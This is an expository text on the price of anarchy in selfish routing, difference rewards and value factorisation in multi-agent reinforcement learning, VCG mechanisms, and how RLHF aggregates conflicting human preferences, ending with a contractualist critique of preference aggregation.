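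*Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) defines the *price of anarchy* as the total cost in equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. If there are several equilibria, the definition uses the worst one. In Pigou's example, the price of anarchy is 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) credits Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) with the measure and Papadimitriou (2001) with the name.

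Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that 4/3 is the highest possible price of anarchy in any road network if the time on each road is a linear function of its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the total. If the second road instead takes x¹⁰ hours, everyone still uses it and takes an hour, but a planner who diverts 21 per cent of the drivers to the first road reduces the average to 0.28 hours. The price of anarchy is then about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the exponent rises. Roughgarden and Tardos also proved that, if delays never fall as traffic rises, selfish drivers never take more time in total than twice as many drivers would take if a planner chose their routes.

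The bound of 4/3 also depends on having many small drivers. Roughgarden gives an example with linear delays and four players who each control a substantial amount of traffic. If they all take their direct routes, the total delay is 4, and nobody gains by switching. But all four taking detours through each other's roads is also an equilibrium, with a total delay of 10. Which equilibrium they reach may depend only on where they start.

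Giving people more options can make the outcome worse. In an example that Dietrich Braess published in 1968, two routes each consist of one road that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. Drivers split evenly, and everyone's journey takes an hour and a half. Then the authorities build a link, with no travel time, that lets drivers use both of the x-hour roads and avoid the other two. Everybody does this, and everyone's journey takes two hours.

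Real traffic may do better than the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate for Singapore that puts the upper bound on the price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* points out that these ratios are meaningful because minutes are the same for every driver and zero minutes is a natural zero. If each of Pigou's drivers also had to spend an hour on other roads, the averages would be 2 and 1.75 hours. The ratio would fall to 8/7, although selfish driving would still waste a quarter of an hour per driver. Since vNM utilities have arbitrary zeros, a price of anarchy calculated from them could be almost any number.

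### Charging for the delay to others

Each driver on the second road spends x hours there, so the total time on the road is x × x, which rises at a rate of 2x as drivers join. Half of this increase is the new driver's own time, and half is delay to other people, which the driver ignores. Pigou proposed charging drivers for this delay. At the best split, the delay is worth half an hour. With a toll of that value, travel time and toll on the second road add up to 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the same as on the first, so nobody wants to switch. Roughgarden shows that tolls of this kind make the best plan an equilibrium in any such network.

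The toll reduces the average time to 3/4 of an hour, but it doesn't by itself make any driver better off. Drivers on the first road still take an hour, and those on the second save half an hour but pay a toll worth half an hour to them. The whole gain goes to whoever collects the toll, so drivers benefit only if they get the money back. The calculation also assumes that an hour is worth the same amount of money to every driver. If it isn't, minimising total time is a different objective from minimising the total money value of that time.

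### Rewards for designed agents

Engineers have more freedom than traffic authorities, because they can decide what each agent tries to maximise. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, compare the problem to antitrust law, which changes what firms gain from certain actions but cannot change the motives people already have.

Wolpert and Tumer require the system to be *factored*, meaning that whenever one agent changes its action and the others don't, its private reward rises if and only if the system objective G rises. Private rewards that add up to G don't guarantee this. For example, selfish drivers' travel times add up to the total travel time, but a driver can shorten their own trip by taking a route that lengthens the total.

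The simplest factored system gives every agent G itself as its reward. Such rewards are aligned by construction, but they are hard to learn from. In a system of a thousand agents, an agent's reward may fall after it makes a good choice because others made bad ones, so it needs many trials to separate the effect of its own action from the noise.

A *difference reward* removes much of this noise. Write a for everyone's actions together, a₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, and c for a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. The agent's reward is then

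Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, c).

The second term is what G would have been if agent i had taken the default action and the others had acted as they did. Agent i can't change that term, so when the agent switches actions, Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G does. The system is therefore factored. Subtracting the term also cancels most of the effect of agents whose contributions have little to do with agent i's. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proves a similar result for teams that learn by adjusting the probabilities of their actions. Subtracting a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action leaves the average adjustment unchanged, and a well-chosen term makes the adjustments less erratic.

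For a driver on Pigou's second road, with "stay at home" as the default, the difference reward is minus the driver's own travel time, minus the delay the driver causes others. The toll creates the same incentive.

### The bar experiments

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) tested difference rewards on a problem adapted from the economist Brian Arthur. Every week, each of 168 simulated agents chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors was worth x × e^(−x/6) to the system, which is highest at six visitors because the bar is dull with fewer and crowded with more. G was the sum of these values over the seven nights.

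There were four times as many agents as the bar could comfortably hold in a week, so the best plan was to send six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The six uncrowded nights are then worth about 2.2 each, or 13.2 in total, and the crowded night is worth almost nothing.

Each agent kept an estimate of its reward for each night, updated the estimate for the night it had just attended, and usually chose a night with a high estimate. The experiment compared three rewards with the same learning procedure: an equal share of the value of the agent's night, G, and the difference between G and what G would have been without the agent's visit. In a second version of the problem, only one night a week counted.

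| Reward | G in a typical run, week 2,000 | Weeks to reach the best result, seven nights | Weeks to reach the best result, one night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 3.25 | Never, and G declined | Never, and G declined |
| G | 6.01 | 6,500 | 1,250 |
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Fewer than 220 | About 250 |

The first column comes from a single run with seven nights, while the convergence times come from averages over 50 runs.

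Equal shares fail because they can reward an agent for a move that lowers G. An agent on the crowded night has a share of almost zero. If it moves to a night with six visitors, its share rises to e^(−7/6), or about 0.31, so it moves. But the move reduces that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18. An agent with a difference reward would receive about −0.03 for moving, so it stays where it is. Under equal sharing, the agents spread out until about 24 attend every night, and each night is worth only 0.44. Although the shares always add up to G, agents who pursue them reduce G to a quarter of its maximum.

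Difference rewards also need less information. An agent can calculate its own from the attendance on the night it chose, whereas G depends on attendance on all seven nights. The default in these experiments removed one visitor from the list. It didn't account for how the other agents would have learned to behave if that agent had never existed, which would have been much harder to work out.

If the agents were people, the best plan would be hard to defend, because it gives 132 of them a miserable evening so that 36 can have a good one. Difference rewards lead agents towards a high G even if G is not worth maximising.

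Difference rewards also don't guarantee the highest G. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that an equilibrium of a factored system maximises G only with respect to changes by one agent at a time. Suppose G is 12 if two agents both choose A, −12 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If neither chooses A, each would lose by switching alone, whether it is rewarded with G or with a difference reward, so G stays at 0.

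*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* tested agents that each decided whether to include a faulty measuring device in a set, with the aim of bringing the set's average error as close to zero as possible. With 100 agents, those rewarded with G did worse than a simple search that tried random changes and kept the improvements. The best results came from a difference reward that subtracts from G its average over the agent's possible actions, instead of its value under one default action. With 1,000 agents, this reward left an error up to twenty times smaller than the simple search did.

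### Difference rewards in 2026

Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and in a random environment the difference may be mostly luck. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, solved this with a simulator that can restore any moment of a fire and replay it with the same random events. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fought a fire on a grid. Each agent's difference reward was the amount of burning that its work prevented in the next step, measured by replaying that step without its work.

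Eight pairs of training runs compared difference rewards with giving every agent the team's reward. Difference rewards lowered the burn score, which measures how long the average cell burned, from 26.6 to 20.9 per cent, and did better in all eight pairs. They also did better in all eight than a reward for treating cells on or next to the fire, so giving agents their own rewards isn't enough by itself.

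Many systems can't replay the past, so they train a network to estimate each agent's contribution. In Moghaddasi's test, this did no better than the shared reward. The networks explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the team's results, but they overestimated the effects of individual actions by factors of 9 to 42. One agent's action has a small effect compared with everything else that happens in a fire, so a network can predict the total accurately and still be badly wrong about the effect of a single action.

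Even exact difference rewards can misstate how much an agent contributes. If two crews treat the same cells in the same way, each earns nothing, because the fire would have been no worse with only one of them, though it might have been much worse with neither. The rewards still correctly show whether one crew should move elsewhere.

Removing an agent can also create a situation that never occurs in practice. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a team in which several agents each examine one region of a scan and another agent combines their findings. To calculate a difference reward, the system deleted one agent's findings and generated the report again. But the combining agent normally receives findings from every region, so the difference partly reflected how well that agent handled missing input.

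### Learning to split a team's value

Instead of calculating each agent's contribution, a team can learn individual values that fit its results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *value decomposition networks*, which Sunehag and colleagues introduced. During training, the system estimates the team's value for each combination of actions as a sum,

Q(a₁, …, aₙ) = Q₁(a₁) + … + Qₙ(aₙ),

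where each Qᵢ also depends on what agent i observes. After training, each agent picks the action with its own highest Qᵢ and doesn't need to consult the others. Together they maximise the estimated total, as in the equation for agents who don't affect each other. Whether they maximise the true total depends on whether the true values can be written as such a sum. That requires the benefit of switching from one action to another to be the same whatever the other agents do.

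Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, use a game in which this fails. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and the team receives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 12 | 0 | 10 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **C** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The team does best when both agents play A, which gives 12. Suppose the team tries all nine combinations equally often and fits a sum of the agents' individual values to the results, minimising the total squared error. Each agent's values are then 3.9 for A, −0.1 for B and 6.6 for C, so both agents play C and the team gets 10. The fitted sum is 13.1 for two Cs and 7.8 for two As. A gets a lower value than C because A averages 7.3 over the partner's three actions, while C always gives 10. A is still the better choice when the partner also plays A.

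QMIX goes beyond addition by combining the individual values with any function that never falls when one of them rises. Agents choosing separately still maximise the estimated total, a property known as *individual-global-max*. But this doesn't help in this game. If the partner plays A, then A is better than C by 12 to 10, and if the partner plays B, then C is better than A by 10 to 0. No fixed pair of values for A and C can represent both facts if a higher value must never reduce the total. When Hu and colleagues trained QMIX on this game, it estimated the value of two As as 0.1, and both agents played C. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) uses the same kind of combination to coordinate teams of language models, so it has the same limitation.

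Hu and colleagues removed the restriction on how the values combine. The restriction had seemed necessary because, without it, a network can fit all nine payoffs perfectly while the agents' separate choices are still wrong. They proved that, under certain technical conditions, solutions with wrong choices are unstable if the agents mostly play the actions they currently rate highest, so a small disturbance moves the learning process away from them. Solutions with the right choices are stable. In their experiment, the unrestricted network learned all nine payoffs and both agents played A. It also beat QMIX on harder tasks in the video game StarCraft II and in simulated football. The proof covers only a single decision, and it doesn't apply if the agents explore all actions equally.

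*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines several methods meant to overcome QMIX's limitation. One of them, QPLEX, can stay permanently on certain bad choices if it starts there. In some games, a team using another, a weighted version of QMIX, would leave the best choice even if it had already found it. The paper's own remedy is to repeat the learning in rounds, each counting only improvements on the previous round's result. In the game above, suppose the first round ends with both agents playing C for a payoff of 10. The second round subtracts 10 from every payoff and replaces negative results with 0, which leaves 2 when both play A and 0 everywhere else, so even the simple sum then leads both agents to play A.

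### When agents report their own utilities

A planner who wants to maximise the sum of people's utilities must find out what they are, and if she asks, people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat must choose among x, y and z, and the planner adds up whatever they tell her. With honest answers the totals are 15, 16 and 14, so y wins. If Ann says that x is worth 13 to her instead of 10, x wins with 18 and she gains 4. But Cat could do the same for z, and Bob for y. With no limit on what people can say, the result depends on who names the largest number.

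Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1 limits how much they can exaggerate but doesn't stop them. Ann's honest figures are 1 for x, 0.6 for y and 0 for z. If she reports 0 for y, y's total drops from 1.6 to 1.0 and x wins with 1.5. Equalising the variances instead makes this lie backfire, because it reduces Ann's weight so much that z, the option she likes least, wins. But a smaller lie still works, because x wins if she reports 0.3 for y.

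Between 1961 and 1973, William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed payments that remove the incentive to lie. Suppose the figures are in pounds, so that Ann would pay up to £4 to have x instead of y. The planner chooses the option with the largest reported total and charges each person for the loss their presence causes the others. The charge is the largest total the others could have had without that person, minus the others' total under the chosen option.

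| | Value of y | Best total for the other two | Their total under y | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 14 (from z) | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Bob | 10 | 15 (from x) | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Cat | 0 | 16 (from y) | 16 | 0 | 0 |

If Ann now exaggerates to get x, the other two have a total of 5 instead of 14, so she pays 9. Her net gain is 10 − 9 = 1, which is less than the 2 she gets by being honest.

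Reporting her true values is best for Ann whatever the others report. Her net gain is her true value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported values for it, minus the best total they could have had without her. She can't affect the last term, so she wants the planner to choose the option that maximises the sum of the first two terms, which it does if she reports her true values. Her net gain is a difference reward, except that the comparison lets the group choose again without her instead of holding its choice fixed. In a single-item auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid under this rule, since that is what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have won it.

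The payments work only under demanding assumptions. What people would pay for an option must not depend on how much they have already paid. They must be able to afford the payments, and somebody must be able to collect them. Each person must also know what the options are worth to them without learning what the others know. Because the sum is measured in money, it gives more weight to the wishes of the rich.

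The money must also leave the group. Ann and Bob pay £13 out of a total benefit of £16, which leaves the group with £3. If the planner had picked z without asking anyone, the three would have kept £14. Returning the £13 in equal shares would weaken the incentive to be honest, because people could then gain by increasing what others pay. For some problems, planners can return part of the money in ways that no one can influence. But in general, no such scheme can make honesty always best, always choose the largest total and keep all the money in the group.

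People can also defeat the scheme by cooperating. If Ann and Cat each claim that x is worth £100 to them, x wins, and neither pays anything because x would have won on the other's claim alone. Ann's net gain rises from 2 to 10 and Cat's from 0 to 5, while Bob gets nothing and the true total falls from 16 to 15.

Without payments, lying is hard to rule out. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if people may rank the options in any way and at least three options can win, every voting rule that always picks a single winner is either dictatorial or sometimes rewards a false ranking.

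Wolpert and Tumer observe that designers of artificial agents don't need auctions or other devices to elicit honesty, because they set the agents' objectives. This is true when one designer builds the whole system, but not when a grid operator has to curtail the output of household solar panels and each household has its own controller, which tries to keep that household's losses low. If the operator minimises the sum of reported losses, each controller does best by overstating what each lost kilowatt costs.

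## Combining many people's preferences when training AI systems

A grid operator can ask each household how much it loses, but developers of language models usually ask people only which of two answers is better. They collect these choices from many people who disagree about what a good answer is. The standard way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

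1. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers from the model, and picks the better answer.
2. The developer fits a *reward model*, which gives every answer y a score r(y). It predicts that a person will pick A over B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.
3. The developer trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Ideally, this multiplies the earlier probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The number β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores.

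The second step usually ignores who made which choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the method treats conflicting choices as noisy observations of one shared truth. That is reasonable if annotators are checking arithmetic, but less so if they disagree about politics or manners. Each answer still gets a single score, so fitting the scores applies some rule for aggregating the annotators' preferences, even if nobody chose that rule.

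### A strong minority

Suppose 60 per cent of people slightly prefer answer A and 40 per cent strongly prefer answer B, and that their utilities are comparable:

| | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent of people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40 per cent of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The best fit has σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6, so A's score is about 0.41 higher than B's. A language model that used to give both answers equally often now gives A 60 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 98 per cent if β is 10. When β is 10, people get an average utility of about 0.37, when they could have had 0.70.

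A better way of fitting the scores wouldn't help, because the recorded choices would be the same if the majority cared strongly and the minority only slightly. In that case, A would be the right answer. Some developers discard even more information by replacing each set of conflicting choices with the majority's choice before they fit the scores, so the reward model learns that A always beats B.

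Pooled choices reflect how much people care only to the extent that people waver over small differences. Suppose that someone whose utilities for two answers differ by d picks the better one with probability σ(ηd), where a larger η means more reliable choices. If η is 10, members of the majority pick A only 73 per cent of the time, while the minority almost always picks B. A then wins 44 per cent of all comparisons, and B gets the higher score. If η is 20, A wins 53 per cent and gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues show that even when people do waver, their choices don't fully determine which answer has the larger sum, unless the probability of picking an answer rises linearly with the difference in utility.

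### Borda scores for answers

With more than two answers, fitting the scores amounts to a Borda count. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. Assume that the developer knows all these shares and that each answer can have any score. When the fit is as good as possible, every answer y satisfies

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y, z),

where both averages run over the answers z that y could face in a comparison. The right-hand side is y's Borda score, expressed as a share of the highest possible score. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so the reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count does. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo derived this equation in 1929 for ranking players in tournaments.

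Like the Borda count, the reward model is sensitive to which other options are included. If Ann, Bob and Cat were the annotators, adding w would put z first, as it did in the Borda count. A similar problem arises when language models produce the same answer in different words. Suppose we add a paraphrase of x to the options x, y and z, and all three people are indifferent between x and the paraphrase. The original three options were tied, but z now leads with 5 points because it beats both versions of x by two votes to one. Each version of x has 4.5 points, and y has 4.

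Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, correct this by giving less weight to answers that have close neighbours. If x and its paraphrase share the weight that x had alone, the three-way tie returns. Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a near-copy then hardly changes the scores, as long as people's preferences differ only slightly between similar answers. The developer still has to decide which answers count as similar.

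A Borda count satisfies the Pareto principle, but a real reward model may not. The model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so its scores can't be set separately for each answer. Suppose its score is always an answer's length multiplied by some fixed number, and everyone ranks a ten-line answer first, a one-line answer second and a two-line answer last. The best-fitting number is positive, because that gets both comparisons with the ten-line answer right. The two-line answer then scores higher than the one-line answer, even though everyone prefers the one-line answer.

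Real reward models use far more features than length. But Ge and colleagues proved that such violations are possible whenever the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, for a broad class of fitting methods that includes the one used in RLHF. Later work extended the result to more flexible models. These theorems don't establish how often violations happen in practice.

### How far pooled training can fall short

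The *distortion* of a rule is the best attainable average utility divided by the average the rule achieves, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the data. In the example with A and B, a model that always gives A achieves an average of 0.36 when 0.70 is attainable, a ratio of about 1.9. If people always pick what they prefer, the ratio has no upper limit. Suppose the majority's utilities are instead 0.01 for A and 0 for B. A still wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, but the average utility is now 0.006 for A and 0.4 for B, a ratio of about 67.

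Gölz and colleagues found limits on distortion when people choose probabilistically. They assume, as Halpern and colleagues report, that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that there are at least three answers, and that everyone chooses according to σ(ηd) with the same η. If training does not penalise the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, the distortion of RLHF is at least about η when η is large, and at most a constant times η². No rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about η/2.

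A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this best guarantee. It compares answers rather than scoring them, and looks for the model that does best against whichever rival model is hardest to beat. For Ann, Bob and Cat, it would give x, y and z a third of the time each, the same lottery that Brandl and Brandt's rule selects. But it can't recover preference strengths that the data don't contain, so if people always pick what they prefer, it gives answer A every time.

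Developers could also collect more information. With one comparison per person, a population in which everyone is indifferent looks the same as one divided evenly between strong supporters and strong opponents. Under certain assumptions about people's utilities, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each is. Developers could then maximise the sum of utilities or any other measure of welfare. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

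### Choosing the welfare effects first

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, estimate each person's preferences separately and then choose among the welfare effects that a model could have. They describe each option by a list of features, such as how long a patient has waited for a kidney. Person n's utility for an option is a weighted sum of its features, with a list of weights θₙ. For each decision, let α be the difference in features between the first option and the second, and q the probability that the model picks the first. The model's *impact* is

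ψ = average of α × (q − ½) over all the decisions it will face.

Person n's average gain over deciding everything by a coin toss is the sum of ψ's entries, each multiplied by the matching weight in θₙ.

The attainable welfare effects form a convex set with flat sides. Each point inside it corresponds to one setting of the model, so a designer can choose the best effects first and then calculate which setting produces them. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise a weighted sum of people's gains, which they justify with Harsanyi's theorem, and they can also set a minimum gain for everyone.

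In the example with A and B, always giving B raises the minority's utility by 0.5 compared with a coin toss and lowers the majority's by 0.05. A floor that forbids making anyone worse off than under a coin toss therefore leaves only the coin toss. But suppose the model faces a second decision equally often, in which the majority prefers C to D by 1 and the minority prefers D to C by 0.1. Always choosing B and C then gives everyone an average gain of 0.225 per decision compared with tossing a coin for both, so the floor does not reduce total utility. When a floor changes the result, the new optimum maximises a weighted sum with extra weight for the people whom the floor protects. As with Negishi weights, we learn those weights only by solving the problem.

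Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that RLHF has the same welfare effects as picking a random annotator for each question and doing what that person would do. The proof assumes that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. If annotators always pick what they prefer, nobody can gain by misreporting, since each person affects only how often the model sides with them. But annotators who hesitate can gain by answering more decisively than they feel.

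In theory, the loss from letting a random person decide has no upper limit. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss in practice using four sets of real choices. In the first, people each made about 400 choices about which of two patients should get a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved in a food-rescue programme each made 45 choices about who should get donated food. The third covers 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, and the fourth is the Moral Machine, a large online survey of trolley problems.

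| Decisions | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The first column shows how much of the largest attainable sum the group loses if one person, picked at random with equal chances, decides. RLHF would lose the same amounts only if annotators were perfectly consistent and contributed equally to every question. The losses are larger where opinion is more evenly divided. A margin of 0.41 corresponds to an average split of about 70 to 30. The trolley figure is the least reliable because the estimated preferences predicted people's other choices only a little better than guessing.

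For the chatbot answers, some people did worse than under a coin toss, whether the model maximised the sum, used RLHF or followed a random person. Guaranteeing each person a minimum prevented this but lowered the average gain, mostly because accommodating a few people's preferences made the results much worse for everyone else.

These sums also need a common unit, which this method bases on how consistently people choose. It infers larger weights θₙ for someone who always favours the same feature than for someone who wavers. A person who answers carelessly therefore counts for less, even if they care just as much about the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't say who should set the social weights or the floors.

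### Averaging priorities for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people what a system for allocating hearts should achieve instead of which patient should get a heart. Respondents compared pairs of results for the whole system. For example, one might save more patients on the waiting list while the other provided more transplants. Their algorithm needed about 40 comparisons per person to estimate the weight each of the 26 respondents gave to six outcomes.

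The researchers scaled each person's weights so that they added up to 1, averaged them across people, and trained an allocation policy to maximise the weighted total. They then compared it with current US policy in a simulation based on real records from April to December 2019.

| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.10 |
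| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 731 |

The new policy scored 95 per cent of what a planner who knew the future could have achieved, against 66 per cent for current policy. A simpler policy, which ignores the other five weights and gives each heart to the patient likely to gain the most life years, scored 92 per cent, or about nine tenths of the improvement. The main benefit of including those weights was a higher transplant rate for patients from poor communities.

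The average also hides disagreement. The weight on survival had a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.20. All the respondents came from academic communities, and patients might have different priorities.

Even the scaling of the weights affects the result. Suppose one person cares only about life years and another cares equally about life years and survival. If each person's weights add up to 1, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), which average to 75 per cent for life years and 25 per cent for survival. If we instead scale each person's weights so that their squares add up to 1, as one phase of the algorithm does, the second person's weights become (0.71, 0.71), and the averages are in the ratio 71 to 29. Both scales represent the two people equally well, but the second gives more influence to those who care about several things.

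### The case against aggregating preferences

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that combined preferences are the wrong target for AI systems, however one combines them. One of their objections is that annotators who pick the less harmful of two answers are applying a standard of harmlessness, not reporting which answer would benefit them, so the total of their judgments need not measure anybody's welfare. If most annotators fail to notice an antisemitic trope, the model will learn to treat it as harmless. Tan and colleagues suggest giving more influence to the people whom an answer could harm, who also tend to know more about the harm.

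Tan and colleagues deny that everyone's preferences fit on one scale. A person may find two options incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Preferences also change over time, and people in oppressive conditions may learn to want less. They therefore reject Harsanyi's premise that rational people and well-designed AI systems must satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

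Other objections are practical. A single AI system that tried to maximise the satisfaction of everyone's preferences would have to gather and process far too much information, the same problem that defeats central planners. No developer has an incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially, and whoever controlled such a system would have enormous power.

Tan and colleagues propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate these norms. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. An assistant should help its user without manipulating them or harming others, and should leave hard personal choices to the user. Preferences would still provide evidence about what people value. This view is *contractualist* because the norms get their authority from a fair agreement, not from how much satisfaction they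 produce.

Supporters of aggregation can reply that people disagree about norms too. Halpern and colleagues note that when developers train a model on a written list of principles, the list itself comes from aggregating people's views, and somebody must decide what to do when principles conflict. Negotiation doesn't avoid this, because what people agree to depends on what each would get without an agreement, as it did when Bob and Cat could threaten Ann with w.

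Tan and colleagues expect that people will agree on a limited set of norms more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. Where they can't agree, an AI system could follow the norms they *would* agree on, or each group could run its own system if it does little harm to outsiders. This seems right for many everyday uses. But someone has to work out what people would agree to, and separate systems don't help when one group's system harms another group.

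Wojtowicz and colleagues argue that developers already set weights by deciding whose choices go into the training data, so making the weights explicit at least lets people contest them. Their floors can also express some of the protections that contractualists want. Tan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders could have a right to veto a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories, even if most users might enjoy it. A designer could maximise the sum on the condition that no copyright holder loses from the chatbot. A contractualist might answer that the veto is a matter of respect and should hold even if the copyright holders would lose nothing.

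A utilitarian can accept many of the practical objections as well. Tan and colleagues themselves distinguish the procedure an AI system follows from the standard by which we judge its results. If a system that tries to maximise total welfare would be inefficient or dangerous, utilitarians have good reason to prefer systems that follow agreed norms, and they can still judge those norms by the total welfare that results. This reply doesn't work against the objection about incomparable options, because if some of people's values have no common scale, there is no total by which to judge the norms.
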